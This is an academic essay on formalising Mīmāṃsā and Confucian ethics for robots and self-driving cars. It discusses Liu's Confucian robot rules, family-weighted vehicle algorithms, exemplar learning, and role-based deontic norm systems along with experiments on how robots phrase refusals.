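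The most serious omission concerns desire. The Śyena command applies to a person who wants to kill an enemy, yet the logics treat "desires to harm an enemy" as a simple proposition with no internal structure, like "it is raining". Śālikanātha, a ninth-century follower of Prabhākara, says that the desire is itself forbidden, and that this is why nobody should ever come under the command. None of the four formulas expresses this. In the model for Prabhākara, a person who has decided to kill but harms nobody has not broken the ban on harm, although on his view the decision already amounts to violence. Adding □(desire → harm) to the later logic for Prabhākara, which has a prohibition operator, would repair this. In that logic, whatever entails a forbidden thing is also forbidden, so F(harm/⊤) would then yield F(desire/⊤), which is Śālikanātha's claim. The logic would still contain no account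 of what a desire is or how a person could give one up.

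## Confucian rules for robots and self-driving cars

Mīmāṃsā scholars worked on a text full of commands. The *Analects* contains few, so anyone who wants Confucian rules for a machine has to write most of them. The philosopher JeeLoo Liu (2023), in *Confucian Robotic Ethics*, derives seven from it. Three of them made up the original version of 2017, which Zhu, Williams and Wen (2019), in *Confucian Robot Ethics*, quote in full. In outline, they are:

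1. A robot must first and foremost fulfil its assigned role.
2. A robot should not inflict on people what they most dislike when it has other options.
3. A robot must help people who are trying to become morally better, unless this would violate the other two rules. It must also refuse to help with projects that would bring out people's bad qualities or produce immorality.

The four later rules ask a robot to be trustworthy, flexible, humble and respectful.

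### Sources in the *Analects*

The role rule comes from zhong, loyalty. In passage 4.15, a disciple sums up Confucius's whole way as loyalty and reciprocity. Liu takes loyalty to be owed to the role one plays, and cites 8.14, where Confucius says that people who do not hold a post should not meddle in its business. In 13.19, Confucius calls for loyalty in dealings with others, which Liu takes to include friends and strangers as well as superiors. These passages support having a robot keep to its job, but they don't put the job before everything else. Liu ranks it first mainly for a modern reason, that a very powerful machine is safer if it has a narrow task.

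The harm rule comes from shu, or reciprocity. Confucius defines it in Analects 15.24 as not imposing on others what you would not wish for yourself, and in 5.12 the disciple Zigong says much the same. Since robots have no wishes, Liu replaces "what you would not wish for yourself" with a programmed scale of human preferences. The rule is weaker than the saying because it covers only what people dislike most and does not apply when there is no alternative.

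The improvement rule comes from ren and stays closest to its source. In 6.30, people with ren who want to establish themselves help to establish others. In 12.16, the exemplary person helps others to realise what is good in them and not what is bad, which gives both halves of the rule. (Tracing a rule to the *Analects* is not the same as tracing it to Confucius. Eno (2015), in *Analects of Confucius*, describes a text that came together over two to three centuries.)

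When Liu applies the rules, a robot's role largely determines what it should do. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. A robot that drives the trolley or works for the railway should divert it, because its duty is to cause the least harm. A robot that is only passing by should do nothing. A self-driving car should not hit a tree and sacrifice its driver to save a school bus, because its duty is to keep the driver safe. The trolley driver and the car both control a vehicle, but only the trolley driver has to minimise deaths. This difference comes from their job descriptions, which are not taken from the *Analects*.

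### Priorities and a hidden diagnosis

The priority order can go into the conditions of the two-place operator O(p/q). Let r mean that the robot fulfils its role, h that it inflicts what people most dislike, and s that it gives the help somebody has asked for. The three rules become four formulas:

- O(r/⊤)
- O(¬h/v), where v means that the robot can fulfil its role without h
- O(s/m ∧ k), where m means that the request serves moral improvement and k that helping is compatible with both r and ¬h
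- O(¬s/w), where w means that the request serves wrongdoing

Defining v involves deciding whether stopping work counts as an option under Liu's phrase "when other options are available". A robot can nearly always stop work, so if stopping counted, the harm rule would regularly override the role rule, which is supposed to come first.

Suppose a care robot looks after an old woman with cancer, and her son tells it to say that her tests were clear if she asks. If the robot's role is to carry out the family's instructions, and deceiving her is wrongdoing, then its role requires it to lie while its duty to refuse wrongdoing forbids it to.

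The formulas are consistent because the two duties have different conditions, as in the Śyena case. In Hansson's semantics, they also determine what the robot should do. In the best worlds where w holds, the robot refuses. But once the son has asked, fulfilling the role means telling the lie, so the robot also abandons its role in those worlds. The result is O(¬r/w), which means the duty to refuse overrides the role rule. A designer who wanted to give the role priority would have to add an exception to the duty to refuse, and then the robot would lie to the patient.

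Liu's text supports both readings. The words "unless doing so would violate" apply only to the duty to help, and Liu presents the duty to refuse as a safeguard against people who want to use robots for evil. But Liu also says that no decision in special circumstances can violate the role's duty. If this rule covers refusals, the safeguard doesn't work against whoever defines the role.

The conflict disappears if either supposition is false. A robot whose role is to care for the woman, rather than to obey her son, has no duty to lie. The lie also may not be wrong in Liu's view, since the trustworthiness rule is deliberately not a ban on lying. Applying the harm rule requires knowing whether she would hate the news or the deception more, and a scale of average preferences could easily be wrong about her.

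The robot might also object. Liu points out that loyalty to a ruler in the *Analects* means offering counsel, not blind obedience. Zhu and colleagues argue that a robot may be justified in remonstrating with a person if their relationship is reliable and trusting, like a friendship. So the care robot could refer the mother to her doctor and tell the son that he ought to talk to her. This seems the best option, but a programmer would have to include it, because the three rules only rank the options the robot already has.

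### A car that protects the family

Liu's car protects its driver because that is its job. Sui and Sunday Grève (2024), in *A Confucian Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a car that gives extra protection to its owner's family. They start from a version of the trolley problem that they think designers have neglected, in which the one person who must die to save five is a relative. A 2016 American study included relatives, though only as passengers. It found that people approved of cars that minimise deaths but were reluctant to buy one.

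Sui and Sunday Grève surveyed two groups of 200 people in China. One group read about a runaway trolley and said whether they would pull the switch. The other read about a self-driving car with failed brakes and said whether they would buy a car that sacrifices one person to save five. Each participant answered for three versions of the story, which differed in who would die.

| Who dies to save the five | Would pull the switch | Would buy the car |
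|---|---|---|
| A stranger | 66.5% | 58% |
| The respondent | 54% | 42% |
| A family member | 33.5% | 37% |

People in both groups were clearly more reluctant to sacrifice a relative than a stranger. Comparing relatives with oneself needs more care, because the paper's chi-squared tests measure whether the same people said yes in two versions, not whether the share of yeses fell. But the test results and percentages together show how many people switched. In the trolley group, 41 people would sacrifice themselves but not a relative, and nobody would do the reverse. In the car group, the numbers were 14 and 4, which is much weaker evidence. Everyone also read the versions in the same order, with the family version last, which could have affected the answers.

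The participants also rated how acceptable each sacrifice was on a seven-point scale, with 4 as neutral. Sacrificing a relative averaged 3.31 in the trolley group and 3.96 in the car group. Sui and Sunday Grève conclude that people find it morally unacceptable, but 3.96 is practically neutral. The questionnaire in their appendix also labels 1 as "totally acceptable", so low averages support their conclusion only if they reversed the numbers before averaging. They probably did, since otherwise sacrificing a relative would have been rated the most acceptable choice despite being the least popular.

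They argue that people may refuse to use an algorithm that ignores partiality, but they don't claim that the surveys prove partiality is right.

The algorithm gives each person a weight between 0 and 1 and picks the option that saves the most weight. In their example, people whom the owner has selected for protection count 0.9 and everyone else counts 0.1. If an option saves f selected people and n others, its value is

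U = 0.9f + 0.1n.

Swerving would save five strangers and kill one relative, for a score of 0.5. Staying on course would do the reverse, for a score of 0.9, so the car stays on course. At these weights, one relative counts as much as nine strangers. The car would save a relative over eight strangers but not over ten, and with exactly nine it would choose at random. When no selected person is involved, the car treats passengers and pedestrians equally and saves the greater number.

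Owners could declare that a relative is in the car, or relatives could carry Bluetooth devices that the car recognises. To prevent abuse, Sui and Sunday Grève suggest that special protection might have to be mutual.

Sui and Sunday Grève call the algorithm Confucian because Confucian ethics makes familial love (qin qin) a foundation of morality, whereas most Western theories treat partiality towards relatives as a psychological fact that morality has to deal with. They cite Mencius, a Confucian of the fourth century BCE, who asked whether anyone really loves a neighbour's newborn as much as a brother's child. Mencius thought that people should begin with this natural love for family and extend it to the rest of society. Sui and Sunday Grève concede that a utilitarian could have stated the same ideas, and say they credit Confucianism for historical reasons.

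That concession is right, because the formula is a weighted sum of lives. The reason for the weights is Confucian, but the formula captures only part of it. It could give cousins and neighbours intermediate weights, but nothing in it corresponds to extending love outwards, and a stranger's weight never rises above 0.1. Sui and Sunday Grève consider the objection that the five pedestrians have families too, and reply that the algorithm has to be acceptable to car owners. This is a sensible point about sales, but it doesn't answer a Confucian who asks whether the owner would want other people's cars to treat the owner's family this way.

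Liu excludes filial piety from robots altogether, arguing that a robot devoted exclusively to its designers or adoptive parents could be very dangerous. Elder's *What Confucian Ethics Can Teach Us About Designing Caregiving Robots* does use the concept, to address problems such as aggression or a history of abuse in elderly patients. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because Liu is discussing a robot's own devotion to a family, while the Confucian car has no family and acts on its owner's devotion.

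### Judgments about particular cases

Both proposals rely on general rules, but some readers think the *Analects* doesn't teach through general rules. When two students ask whether to put a lesson into practice at once, Confucius tells the first to consult his father and elder brother and the second to go ahead. He explains that the first has too much energy and the second hangs back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this passage as a reason to read other remarks in the book as advice to a particular person rather than generalisations.

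A logician can easily write the advice as O(consult/eager) and O(act/hesitant), but Confucius never lists which features of a student matter, and the next student may have one that nobody has thought of. More generally, *Guidance through Principles vs. Concepts/Terms*, a post on the blog Warp, Weft, and Way, suggests that early Confucians wanted to grasp terms such as ren and li and see when they applied, whereas modern Western theorists look for correct principles of action. In *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI*, Seok (2024) draws a similar worry from passage 2.12, "the exemplary person is not a vessel", meaning not a tool with a fixed use. Seok reports that many Confucian scholars consider a programmed Confucian a contradiction in terms.

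Liu accepts much of this, saying that Confucian ethics is not rule-governed and that extracting rules from it takes a "liberal interpretation". The later rule about flexibility doesn't help. It tells a robot to make the most appropriate decision for the situation, but the difficulty was working out what is appropriate. The objection goes too far, though, if it means that the *Analects* contains no principles. The saying about not imposing on others is a very general principle, and Confucius recommends it for a whole lifetime. The objection is more convincing as a claim that the book's principles don't determine Confucius's judgments about particular cases. For example, no rule about honesty or family loyalty, taken alone, yields what he says about the stolen sheep.

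### Learning from exemplary people

If rules are not enough, a machine might learn from people who judge well. The *Analects* offers the junzi, the exemplary person, as a model, and devotes most of a chapter to how Confucius behaved, including how he leaned forward in his carriage when he passed someone in mourning. Olberding argues that the book's authors admired such people first and only later tried to explain in general terms what made them good.

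Olberding borrows this idea from Zagzebski (2010), in *Exemplarist Virtue Theory*, who defines moral concepts by pointing to exemplars. People could pick out water long before they knew its chemistry, and on this theory they can likewise pick out good people through admiration without a definition of goodness. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, turned the same theory into logic, in four steps:

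- A learner admires another agent's action if the learner is pleased by it and believes that the agent did it and that its total utility was positive.
- An agent whose actions the learner admires n times is an exemplar for that learner.
- A trait is a pair ⟨σ, α⟩, where σ is a type of situation and α is the type of action that the agent performs in it. The learner finds it by generalising over several observed cases.
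- A learner who believes that an exemplar has the trait ⟨σ, α⟩ adopts it, and from then on does α whenever σ holds.

The generalising step replaces whatever differs between cases with a variable. If an exemplar is honest when talking with Jack and with Jill, the learner infers honesty when talking with anyone: ∀x (talkingWith(x) → honesty). This step needs only a few examples, far fewer than most machine learning needs.

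In a small simulation, a seller correctly described one item as new and another as old. An observer learned from this to describe items truthfully and answered correctly about a third item. The theorem prover took 3.6 seconds. The input already stated that the observer regarded the seller as an exemplar, so the simulation tested only whether the observer could generalise from the seller's behaviour. Govindarajulu and colleagues call the formalisation "initial" and say that it still needs an account of uncertainty, more realistic cases and a source for its utilities.

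Those utilities are also a problem for exemplarists. Zagzebski and Olberding want admiration to come before any standard of goodness, but in the logic nobody can admire an action without first believing it has positive utility.

The logic has a more basic difficulty as a model of learning from a junzi, because the learner takes away a rule. Suppose a robot watched Confucius advise the two students. If it described both situations as "a student asks whether to act at once", it would find opposite advice in the same situation and could generalise only to "give some advice". To learn the right lesson, it would already have to know that temperament matters. The trait from the market simulation also fails in the sheep case, because a son who was truthful with everyone would tell the governor about his father, whereas Confucius says the son should cover up for him.

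The logic also counts a person as virtuous if enough agents regard them as an exemplar. *Moral Exemplars in the Analects*, a review of Olberding's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, cites two passages from the Analects that conflict with this. In 4.3, only people with ren can like and dislike others properly, and in 13.24, the good people of a village like a worthy person and the bad ones hate them. The reviewer adds that exemplars have faults, so learners need a general standard for what not to copy. A learner could give more weight to the admiration of good people, but it would first have to identify them.

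Exemplar learning therefore answers part of the objection. It puts judgments about cases first, as the *Analects* does, and it explains why the book records Confucius's manners in such detail. But it doesn't supply the sense of which details matter that the objectors thought a list of rules would miss. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists as an open question how agents that learn by trial and error could acquire context-sensitive role obligations inspired by ren.

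### Robots without moral sprouts

A different objection comes from Mencius, who held that people are born with four moral feelings, which he called sprouts: compassion, shame, deference, and a sense of right and wrong. In his best-known example, anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, and not from a wish to please the parents or win a good reputation. With cultivation, the sprouts grow into the virtues. Robots have no such feelings, so they seem to have nothing from which Confucian virtue could grow.

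Liu grants that robots lack the sprouts but argues that functional morality is enough. A machine that has the Confucian principles built in and acts on them qualifies as a moral agent, "albeit artificial". Its preference scale gives harm to others a negative value, which plays the same role in its decisions as an aversion to harming people plays in ours.

Liu accepts a Confucian robot that only behaves as though it had Mencius's moral sprouts, but argues against Kantian robots partly because machines have no free will, which Kant considered essential to moral agency. By the same reasoning, behaving as though it were free should be enough for a Kantian robot. Liu also notes that a robot on a footbridge, deciding whether to push a man onto the track to stop a trolley, would not go through the emotional struggle that people do. It would refuse because pushing him breaks its rules, whereas Mencius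 thought that morality begins in feelings.

The reply is still good if the aim is acceptable conduct. *Too Perfect to Be Like a Human?*, an article on emotional AI in health care, objects that such systems only simulate emotion and lack a virtuous character. That may not matter to a patient who needs lifting out of bed. But if the aim is a machine that actually has ren, the objection succeeds unless having feelings depends only on how a system functions, and philosophers of mind disagree about that.

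Functional morality requires more than the three rules provide, even as a standard for conduct. If a delivery robot passed Mencius's child at the well, the rules would give it no duty to stop. Rescue is not part of its role, the harm rule covers only harm the robot inflicts, and the improvement rule concerns moral improvement. Liu also says that a robot assists only when somebody requests it, and the child hasn't asked. The later rule about acting appropriately might cover the case, but only if the robot can already tell what is appropriate.

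A programmer could add a duty of rescue that a robot could carry out without feeling. But besides motivating people who already know their duty, the sprout of compassion makes them notice when a situation calls for action, even if nobody has described that situation in advance. A functional substitute would have to do this too. Seok notes that Liu has elsewhere suggested giving robots an affective structure, which is a more promising route to such a substitute than adding more rules.

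## Confucian roles as conditions on a robot's norms

Liu's robot has one role, which outranks its other rules. A group based mainly at the Colorado School of Mines instead makes a relationship part of the condition of every norm, so a robot can owe one thing to its student and another to its supervisor. *The Confucian Matador* (Williams, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) sets out the plan. It follows the role ethics of Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont, in which a person's duties come from their relationships.

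### Five relationships for robots

Early Confucians recognised five cardinal relationships: ruler and minister, father and son, husband and wife, older and younger, and friend and friend. Williams and colleagues think that only friendship clearly applies to robots, so they propose a new list.

| Relationship | Basis | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and ownee | Ownership | An elderly person and their service robot |
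| Supervisor and subordinate | Rank in an organisation | An employee who gives a robot a cleaning job |
| Adept and novice | Expertise | A robot tutor and a child |
| Teammates | Shared work | A robot and an astronaut doing maintenance |
| Friends | Social ties | A robot companion and a child in hospital |

Designers can add to the list. They must decide who the robot has each relationship with. An owner is usually a particular person, but a shop robot may have to treat anyone it identifies as a customer as its supervisor.

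The new list of supervisors, teammates and friends leaves out the family. This is a large omission because Zhu, Williams and Wen (2021), in *Role-based Morality, Ethical Pluralism, and Morally Capable Robots*, say that for Confucians all roles start from the family. They also find role ethics in Epictetus, a Stoic philosopher who derived duties from being somebody's sibling, neighbour or fellow citizen. The new list would suit him about as well as Confucius. The hope that robots will help people improve themselves is the more distinctively Confucian part of the project.

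### From a role to a norm

In the notation of Williams and colleagues, an actor is an agent in a role, such as Student(Jake). A norm has the form

N := R ∧ C ⇒ A.

R is a set of one or more actors, C is a set of conditions on the context, which may be empty, and A is an action that suits the role. Their example is that a police officer on duty can give a ticket to a speeding driver:

{Police(X), Driver(Y)} ∧ {on_duty(X) ∧ speeding(Y)} ⇒ issue_tickets(X, Y).

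One-place roles are good enough here, because an officer may ticket any driver. They are not good enough for teachers. A norm with {Teacher(X), Student(Y)} on the left and "X marks Y's essays" on the right would let every teacher mark every student's essays, including those of students at other schools. Williams and colleagues say that such roles are not relational in the way a Confucian approach would want. They therefore suggest writing each role together with its inverse, and inferring the pair from ordinary facts:

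{teach_course(X, Z) ∧ enroll_in_course(Y, Z)} ⇒ {teacher_of(X, Y), student_of(Y, X)}.

Half of the pair is logically redundant, since X is Y's teacher exactly when Y is X's student. Having two places instead of one lets a norm specify to whom a duty is owed, which the index in STIT logic cannot do.

### What an uncertainty interval means

A robot may mistake one face for another or rely on an old class list. Williams and colleagues therefore attach an interval to each part of a norm:

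N[αN, βN] := R[αR, βR] ∧ C[αC, βC] ⇒ A[αA, βA].

The intervals come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for reasoning from incomplete evidence. In the similar notation of *A Belief-Function Logic*, the lower number measures the strength of belief that a statement is true, and one minus the upper number measures the strength of belief that it is false. The gap between the two numbers is belief not committed to either side. If a lift has broken down on half of its many trips, "the lift will work" gets [0.5, 0.5]. If nobody knows anything about the lift, the same statement gets [0, 1]. A single probability of 0.5 could stand for either situation. *Understanding Evidential Reasoning* (Ruspini, Lowrance and Strat, 1992) defends intervals as a way to represent this kind of ignorance.

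An interval on A measures how well the evidence supports the claim that the action suits the role, not how good the action is or how strong the duty to do it is.

### A tutor before and during an exam

Williams and colleagues give no numbers, so the ones in this example are invented. The example also needs a way of getting from the intervals on a rule and its premises to an interval on the conclusion. Premaratne, Murthi and Scheutz, in *Data Fusion with Imperfect Implication Rules*, derive bounds for this purpose. A simpler method will do here, which assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent:

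- the conclusion's lower number is the product of the lower numbers of the premises and the rule
- its upper number is 1 − p(1 − β), where p is the product of the premises' lower numbers and β is the rule's upper number

Suppose Nao, a small humanoid robot, teaches a logic course. The timetable confirms this, so teach_course(Nao, logic) gets [1, 1]. Jesse's name is on a week-old class list. This is strong evidence of enrolment and nothing counts against it, so enroll_in_course(Jesse, logic) gets [0.9, 1]. The rule that turns course facts into roles is true by definition and gets [1, 1]. The lower number for teacher_of(Nao, Jesse) is 1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the upper number is 1. student_of(Jesse, Nao) gets the same interval.

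Next comes a norm that lets teachers give students the answers to practice questions while they are revising:

{teacher_of(X, Y), student_of(Y, X)} ∧ {revising(Y)} ⇒ give_answer(X, Y).

The robot's confidence in this norm is very high, at [0.95, 1]. Jesse has a book open and is chatting, so revising(Jesse) gets [0.8, 0.9]. The lower bound for giving the answer is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.68. If the designer lets the robot act on anything above 0.6, it answers Jesse's question.

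An hour later the books are shut and the room is silent. The relationship has not changed, but revising(Jesse) drops to [0.05, 0.1].

| Statement | Revision class | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Nao is Jesse's teacher | [0.9, 1] | [0.9, 1] |
| Jesse is revising | [0.8, 0.9] | [0.05, 0.1] |
| Giving the answer suits the role | [0.68, 1] | [0.04, 1] |

The robot no longer gives the answer, because it has almost no support for doing so. But the upper number is still 1, which means that nothing counts against giving it. The robot has therefore lost its permission to give the answer but isn't prohibited from doing so. To prohibit the answer, the designer has to add a norm for exams, and the 2020 format has no symbol for "forbidden". It also doesn't distinguish what an officer may do from what an officer must do.

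### The version that runs

In 2022, Wen, Han and Williams, in *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, turned the plan into a program and supplied the missing symbol. They store relationships as a graph, in which each agent is a point and each relationship is a line labelled with a pair of roles. Each norm now carries one of the deontic operators O, P and F. The exam norm is

taking_exam(Y) ∧ Rel(X, Y, Teacher, Student) ⇒ F Act(X, give_answer(X, Y)).

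When somebody asks the robot to do something, the program looks for norms that forbid the action and whose context and relationship are both among its stored facts. If Jesse asks for the answer to question 7 during the exam, the program finds the norm above and the robot refuses. This version drops the intervals, so a fact is either stored or not. The intervals would be easy to restore. With taking_exam(Jesse) at [0.9, 0.95] and the norm at [0.95, 1], the prohibition gets a lower bound of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.77.

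The program avoids the paradoxes of standard deontic logic, including the contradiction in Chisholm's story about Jones, because it matches norms against facts and never derives one obligation from another. But this also means that if Jesse asks the robot to write the answer on the board, the program finds no prohibition unless somebody has listed that action too. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only requests for actions that are wrong in themselves, and that a robot may also need to refuse a harmless goal because of the steps required to reach it.

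The problem is more serious if Jesse drops the course. The relationship then disappears from the graph, along with the prohibition. A cleaning robot in the exam room would also have no reason to withhold the answers, because it is not a teacher. A norm against helping anyone cheat would fix this, but role ethics was meant to replace general rules of that kind. A designer could instead add "stranger" as a sixth relationship, but would still have to specify what strangers owe one another. This addition has some Confucian support. *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot* (Zhu, Williams and colleagues, 2020) cites the idea of care with distinction, on which obligations are strongest towards intimates and weaker, but not absent, towards strangers.

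### Where the verdicts come from

The formula determines when a norm applies but not which norms the robot should have. Williams and colleagues say that designers must specify which actions are benevolent in each role, or give the robot a way to assess this. They accept that the assessment might use "some form of utilitarian calculus" or a set of deontic norms. They find it less clear how to compute with virtue ethics or care ethics. In their view, the result would still have a Confucian basis because relational roles would remain the underlying representation.

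This seems too generous. Suppose two robots have the same relationships, but one has a utilitarian module and the other has a list of duties. Jesse will lose a scholarship by failing the exam, and nobody would find out if the robot helped a little. The utilitarian robot might well conclude that a benevolent teacher gives the answer, while the other robot refuses. The robots apply different standards of good teaching, and nothing Confucian in either one determines which standard is right.

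Philosophers have a similar dispute about people. Zhu and colleagues report that the political theorist Daniel Bell distinguishes a strong claim, that roles determine the content of our obligations, from a weak one, that roles only limit what we ought to do. Ames holds the strong claim, but Bell prefers the weak one because a role's duties change over time and roles can conflict, so people need moral standards from outside their roles. A hybrid robot fits Bell's position better than Ames's.

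Conflicts can also arise within a single role. Zhu and colleagues describe a robot caregiver whose patient refuses to take medication. The robot's role includes promoting the patient's wellbeing and respecting the patient's choices. Both norms are conditional on the same relationship, so describing it in more detail won't rank them. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the robot needs a more fundamental principle.

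### Reasoning, speaking and acting

Williams and colleagues distinguish three ways a robot can be Confucian. It can reason with roles, as the exam program does. It can talk about roles when it explains itself. Or it can act in ways a Confucian would approve of, regardless of how it reasons or what it says.

Their example of the second is a robot that refuses to fetch an unattended wallet. It could say that taking the wallet would be stealing, which is wrong, or that the wallet belongs to its friend Sean and a good friend would not take it. A robot with no representation of friendship could still produce the friendship explanation from a template. Williams and colleagues point out that this would make the robot less transparent, because its explanation would not reflect how it reached its decision.

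For the third of Liu's principles, a designer might ask whether the robot encourages users to reflect on their own conduct. Williams and colleagues would use all three as standards for judging a design, because they doubt that anyone could program a robot to follow such general laws.

The choice of words matters because robots can affect what people consider acceptable. Zhu, Williams and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which somebody told a robot to destroy "the computer" in a room with two computers. The robot only asked which one. After reading or watching this exchange, participants thought it more acceptable to destroy a computer than they had before.

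### Experiments on role-based language

Zhu, Williams and colleagues suggested that talking about roles might prompt more reflection than talking about rules. A listener told only that "a good instructor wouldn't do that" has to work out what is wrong with the request. In a preliminary 2019 study, Wen, Jackson and colleagues compared the two kinds of language in a case of proposed cheating. The robot refused by saying either "cheating is wrong" or "a good instructor wouldn't do that", and the researchers also tested questions and rebukes. Role-based and rule-based language were equally good at promoting trust and conveying the robot's reasoning. But role-based language may have been worse at encouraging some forms of mindfulness and self-reflection, contrary to what Zhu, Williams and colleagues suggested.

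*Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms* (Wen, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports four larger experiments with 316 American crowdworkers in total. Participants twice counted the words "a", "an" and "the" in a passage from an 1847 book about trades. Between the two tasks, they watched a video of a Nao robot giving one of three messages. In the norm-based message, the robot said that participants were obliged to provide high-quality data if they accepted payment. In the role-based message, it said that a good paid research participant helps researchers by providing such data. In the control message, it only thanked them. Participants also answered a survey about their attitudes to paid work, the timing of which varied between experiments.

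| Experiment | Participants | Order | Effect of the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | Survey, task, message, survey, task | None found |
| 2 | 48 | Survey, task, message, task, survey | Role-based message improved attitudes |
| 3 | 108 | Task, message, task, survey | None found |
| 4 | 105 | Task, message, survey, task | Role-based message improved accuracy |

The researchers expected the norm-based message to work better over such a short time, but it never did. They measured the evidence with Bayes factors. A factor of 15 means the results are 15 times more likely if the message made a difference than if it made none, and a factor between 1/3 and 3 is inconclusive. The factor was 15.1 for accuracy in the fourth experiment, but only 3.1 for attitudes in the second.

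Wen and colleagues think the survey in the fourth experiment gave people a chance to reflect on the robot's message before the second task. The first experiment also had a survey at that point, but without the same result. They suggest that its participants may have had less room for improvement because they had already filled in the survey before the first task. This is possible, but they thought of it after seeing the data. They tested for an effect 16 times across the four experiments, found one twice, and warn that some findings may be false positives.

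The fourth experiment therefore needed a replication. Wen, Kim and colleagues later ran one with 119 participants, reported in *On Further Reflection... Moral Reflections Enhance Robotic Moral Persuasive Capability*. They kept the counting task and the two moral messages. Half of the participants then wrote about what the robot had said and how convincing it was, in two stages of at least three minutes and 300 characters each. The others went straight to the second task.

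Participants who did the exercise made 3.6 fewer errors on average in the second task than in the first, compared with 0.2 fewer for those who didn't. The Bayes factor for the exercise was 34.8. The framing of the message made no apparent difference, with odds of about five to one against an effect, and the exercise helped no more after the role-based message than after the norm-based one. Participants who heard about roles used more role-related words in their writing but were no more accurate.

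The advantage of role-based language in the fourth experiment did not replicate, while the effect of reflection did. The reflection exercise took at least six minutes and may have signalled that the researchers cared about careful work, so the pause or the signal could explain its effect. A comparison group that wrote about something other than the robot's message would have helped to separate these explanations from moral reflection. There was also no group without a moral message, so the replication can't show that the robot's words had any effect.

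The 2022 study of the exam program instead examined which explanations people find convincing. Each of 120 participants watched four videos in which a robot refused a request. The robot was a subordinate, a teacher, a teammate or a friend, and it gave no reason, a reason about the context, a reason about its role, or both kinds of reason.

Overall, participants trusted the robot's reliability, capability and ethics more, and thought it more intelligent, when it gave any of these reasons for refusing than when it gave none. Which reason worked best depended on the case. For the subordinate, mentioning the role helped most. For the teacher, saying "a good teacher should not give their student answers" led to less trust in the robot's reliability and capability than mentioning the exam. For the friend, the reason made little difference.

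Wen, Han and Williams considered whether people dislike robots that invoke authority over them, but rejected this because the robot teacher did well when it mentioned both its role and the exam. Their better explanation is that citing the role alone was misleading, because it suggested that somebody who was not Jesse's teacher could have given the answer. The same gap let the cleaning robot help Jesse cheat, and the participants seem to have noticed it in the robot's explanation. These experiments are evidence against norms that depend on roles alone. The persuasion studies are weaker evidence about the formula, since a robot could deliver either message without any system of norms.

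### Persons made of relationships

Ames and Rosemont hold that a person is "the totality of roles" lived in relation to particular others, with no separate self that first exists and then becomes a daughter, a friend and a teacher. First-order logic, the basis of the norms above, seems to put individuals first. A model begins with a set of individuals, and a relation such as teacher_of is a set of pairs taken from it, so one can delete every pair and still have all the individuals. The incompatibility objection is that the logic therefore presupposes persons who exist independently of their relationships, which Confucian role ethics denies.

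One reply is that the individuals in the model don't have to be persons in this sense. They could be the bodies that a robot tracks with its cameras. In the graph of Wen, Han and Williams, the norms depend only on relationships and facts about the context, so the robot would behave the same way if a programmer consistently replaced the name "Jesse" with another. A defender of role ethics could then say that a point is only a label, and that a person is the point together with all its lines.

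The critic can answer that the graph still allows a point with no lines, which would be somebody with no roles. A logician can rule this out with an axiom:

∀x ∃y (x ≠ y ∧ Related(x, y)).

The axiom guarantees that everybody has a relationship with somebody else. It does not express the idea that relationships make people who they are, because first-order logic has no standard way to express that one thing exists in virtue of another. For the same reason, the logic does not express the idea that individuals come first, even though textbooks define a model's individuals before its relations. The logic therefore omits the disputed thesis but does not contradict it.

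Peimin Ni, who defends Ames and Rosemont, offers another way to avoid the contradiction. Zhu and colleagues report that Ni thinks it would be dangerous for role ethics to assume that humans are metaphysically relational beings, because it would then have to fix in advance what is good in each role. If Ni is right, role ethics makes no claim about the ultimate nature of persons that the logic could contradict.

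But Ni's reply creates a new difficulty for the robot. Ni says that role ethics judges right and wrong through the particular interactions of the people who live the roles, not by "preset standards of abstract, generalized roles". A base of norms about teachers and students consists of such standards. This objection is stronger than the one about individuals, because it concerns what the robot will do. Teachers who share a role may owe quite different things to different students, and Confucius himself gave opposite advice to the eager student and the hesitant one.

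Zhu, Williams and Wen suggest a compromise. A companion robot would arrive at the home of its owner, Tina, with some general obligations, then refine or drop them as it learned about her goals and habits. Tina would also reflect on her own role towards the robot. This is closer to what Ni describes, but the formula would need to add at least a way to revise norms and a standard for telling better revisions from worse ones. Inferring norms from people's behaviour supplies only part of this, since people often behave badly in their roles.

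A Confucian might notice a further limitation, which is that the graph stores only current relationships. A robot that taught Jesse for ten years has no tie to Jesse once the course ends. For Ames, moral conduct is what helps people grow in the relationships they share, and growth takes time. A programmer could add former_teacher_of, but that label wouldn't record what happened between the robot and Jesse.

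### Hierarchy and patriarchy

Most of the five traditional relationships rank one party above the other, and so do three of the five for robots. Williams and colleagues chose Confucian role ethics partly because it focuses on hierarchical roles, which they expect to govern how robots fit into society. Ranking is not always objectionable. A child has good reason to accept guidance from a competent tutor, and few people want a robot vacuum cleaner to have as much say as its owner.

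The worry is who writes the norms and what those norms protect. In one of the 2022 videos, somebody asks the robot to tell Riley to take out the trash. The robot refuses because Riley is its supervisor and a good subordinate should not give commands to a supervisor. Passing on such a request harms nobody, so the norm seems to protect only Riley's rank. Wen, Han and Williams warn that systems like theirs might represent only the values and goals of people in power, and they call for work on how to elicit norms from marginalised groups.

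Patriarchy is a particular danger, because robots will have to recognise relationships among people even if they take no part in them. Williams and colleagues propose replacing "husband and wife" with "spouse and spouse", and say that designers would also have to re-evaluate what counts as good conduct in a marriage. The second step matters more, because a norm could use the neutral label and still list "X is a woman" among the conditions under which X should cook. A simple check is to swap the sex of everyone in the store of facts and see whether any verdict changes. This would catch explicit discrimination, but not a norm that assigns the cooking to "the spouse who earns less".

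The philosopher Kathleen Higgins objects more broadly that Ames's role ethics idealises the family, and that strong demands to conform to roles can oppress sexual minorities and others who perform their roles atypically. A robot could make this worse because it would make only the exceptions written into its program, whereas human relatives often make quiet exceptions for an unusual son or daughter.

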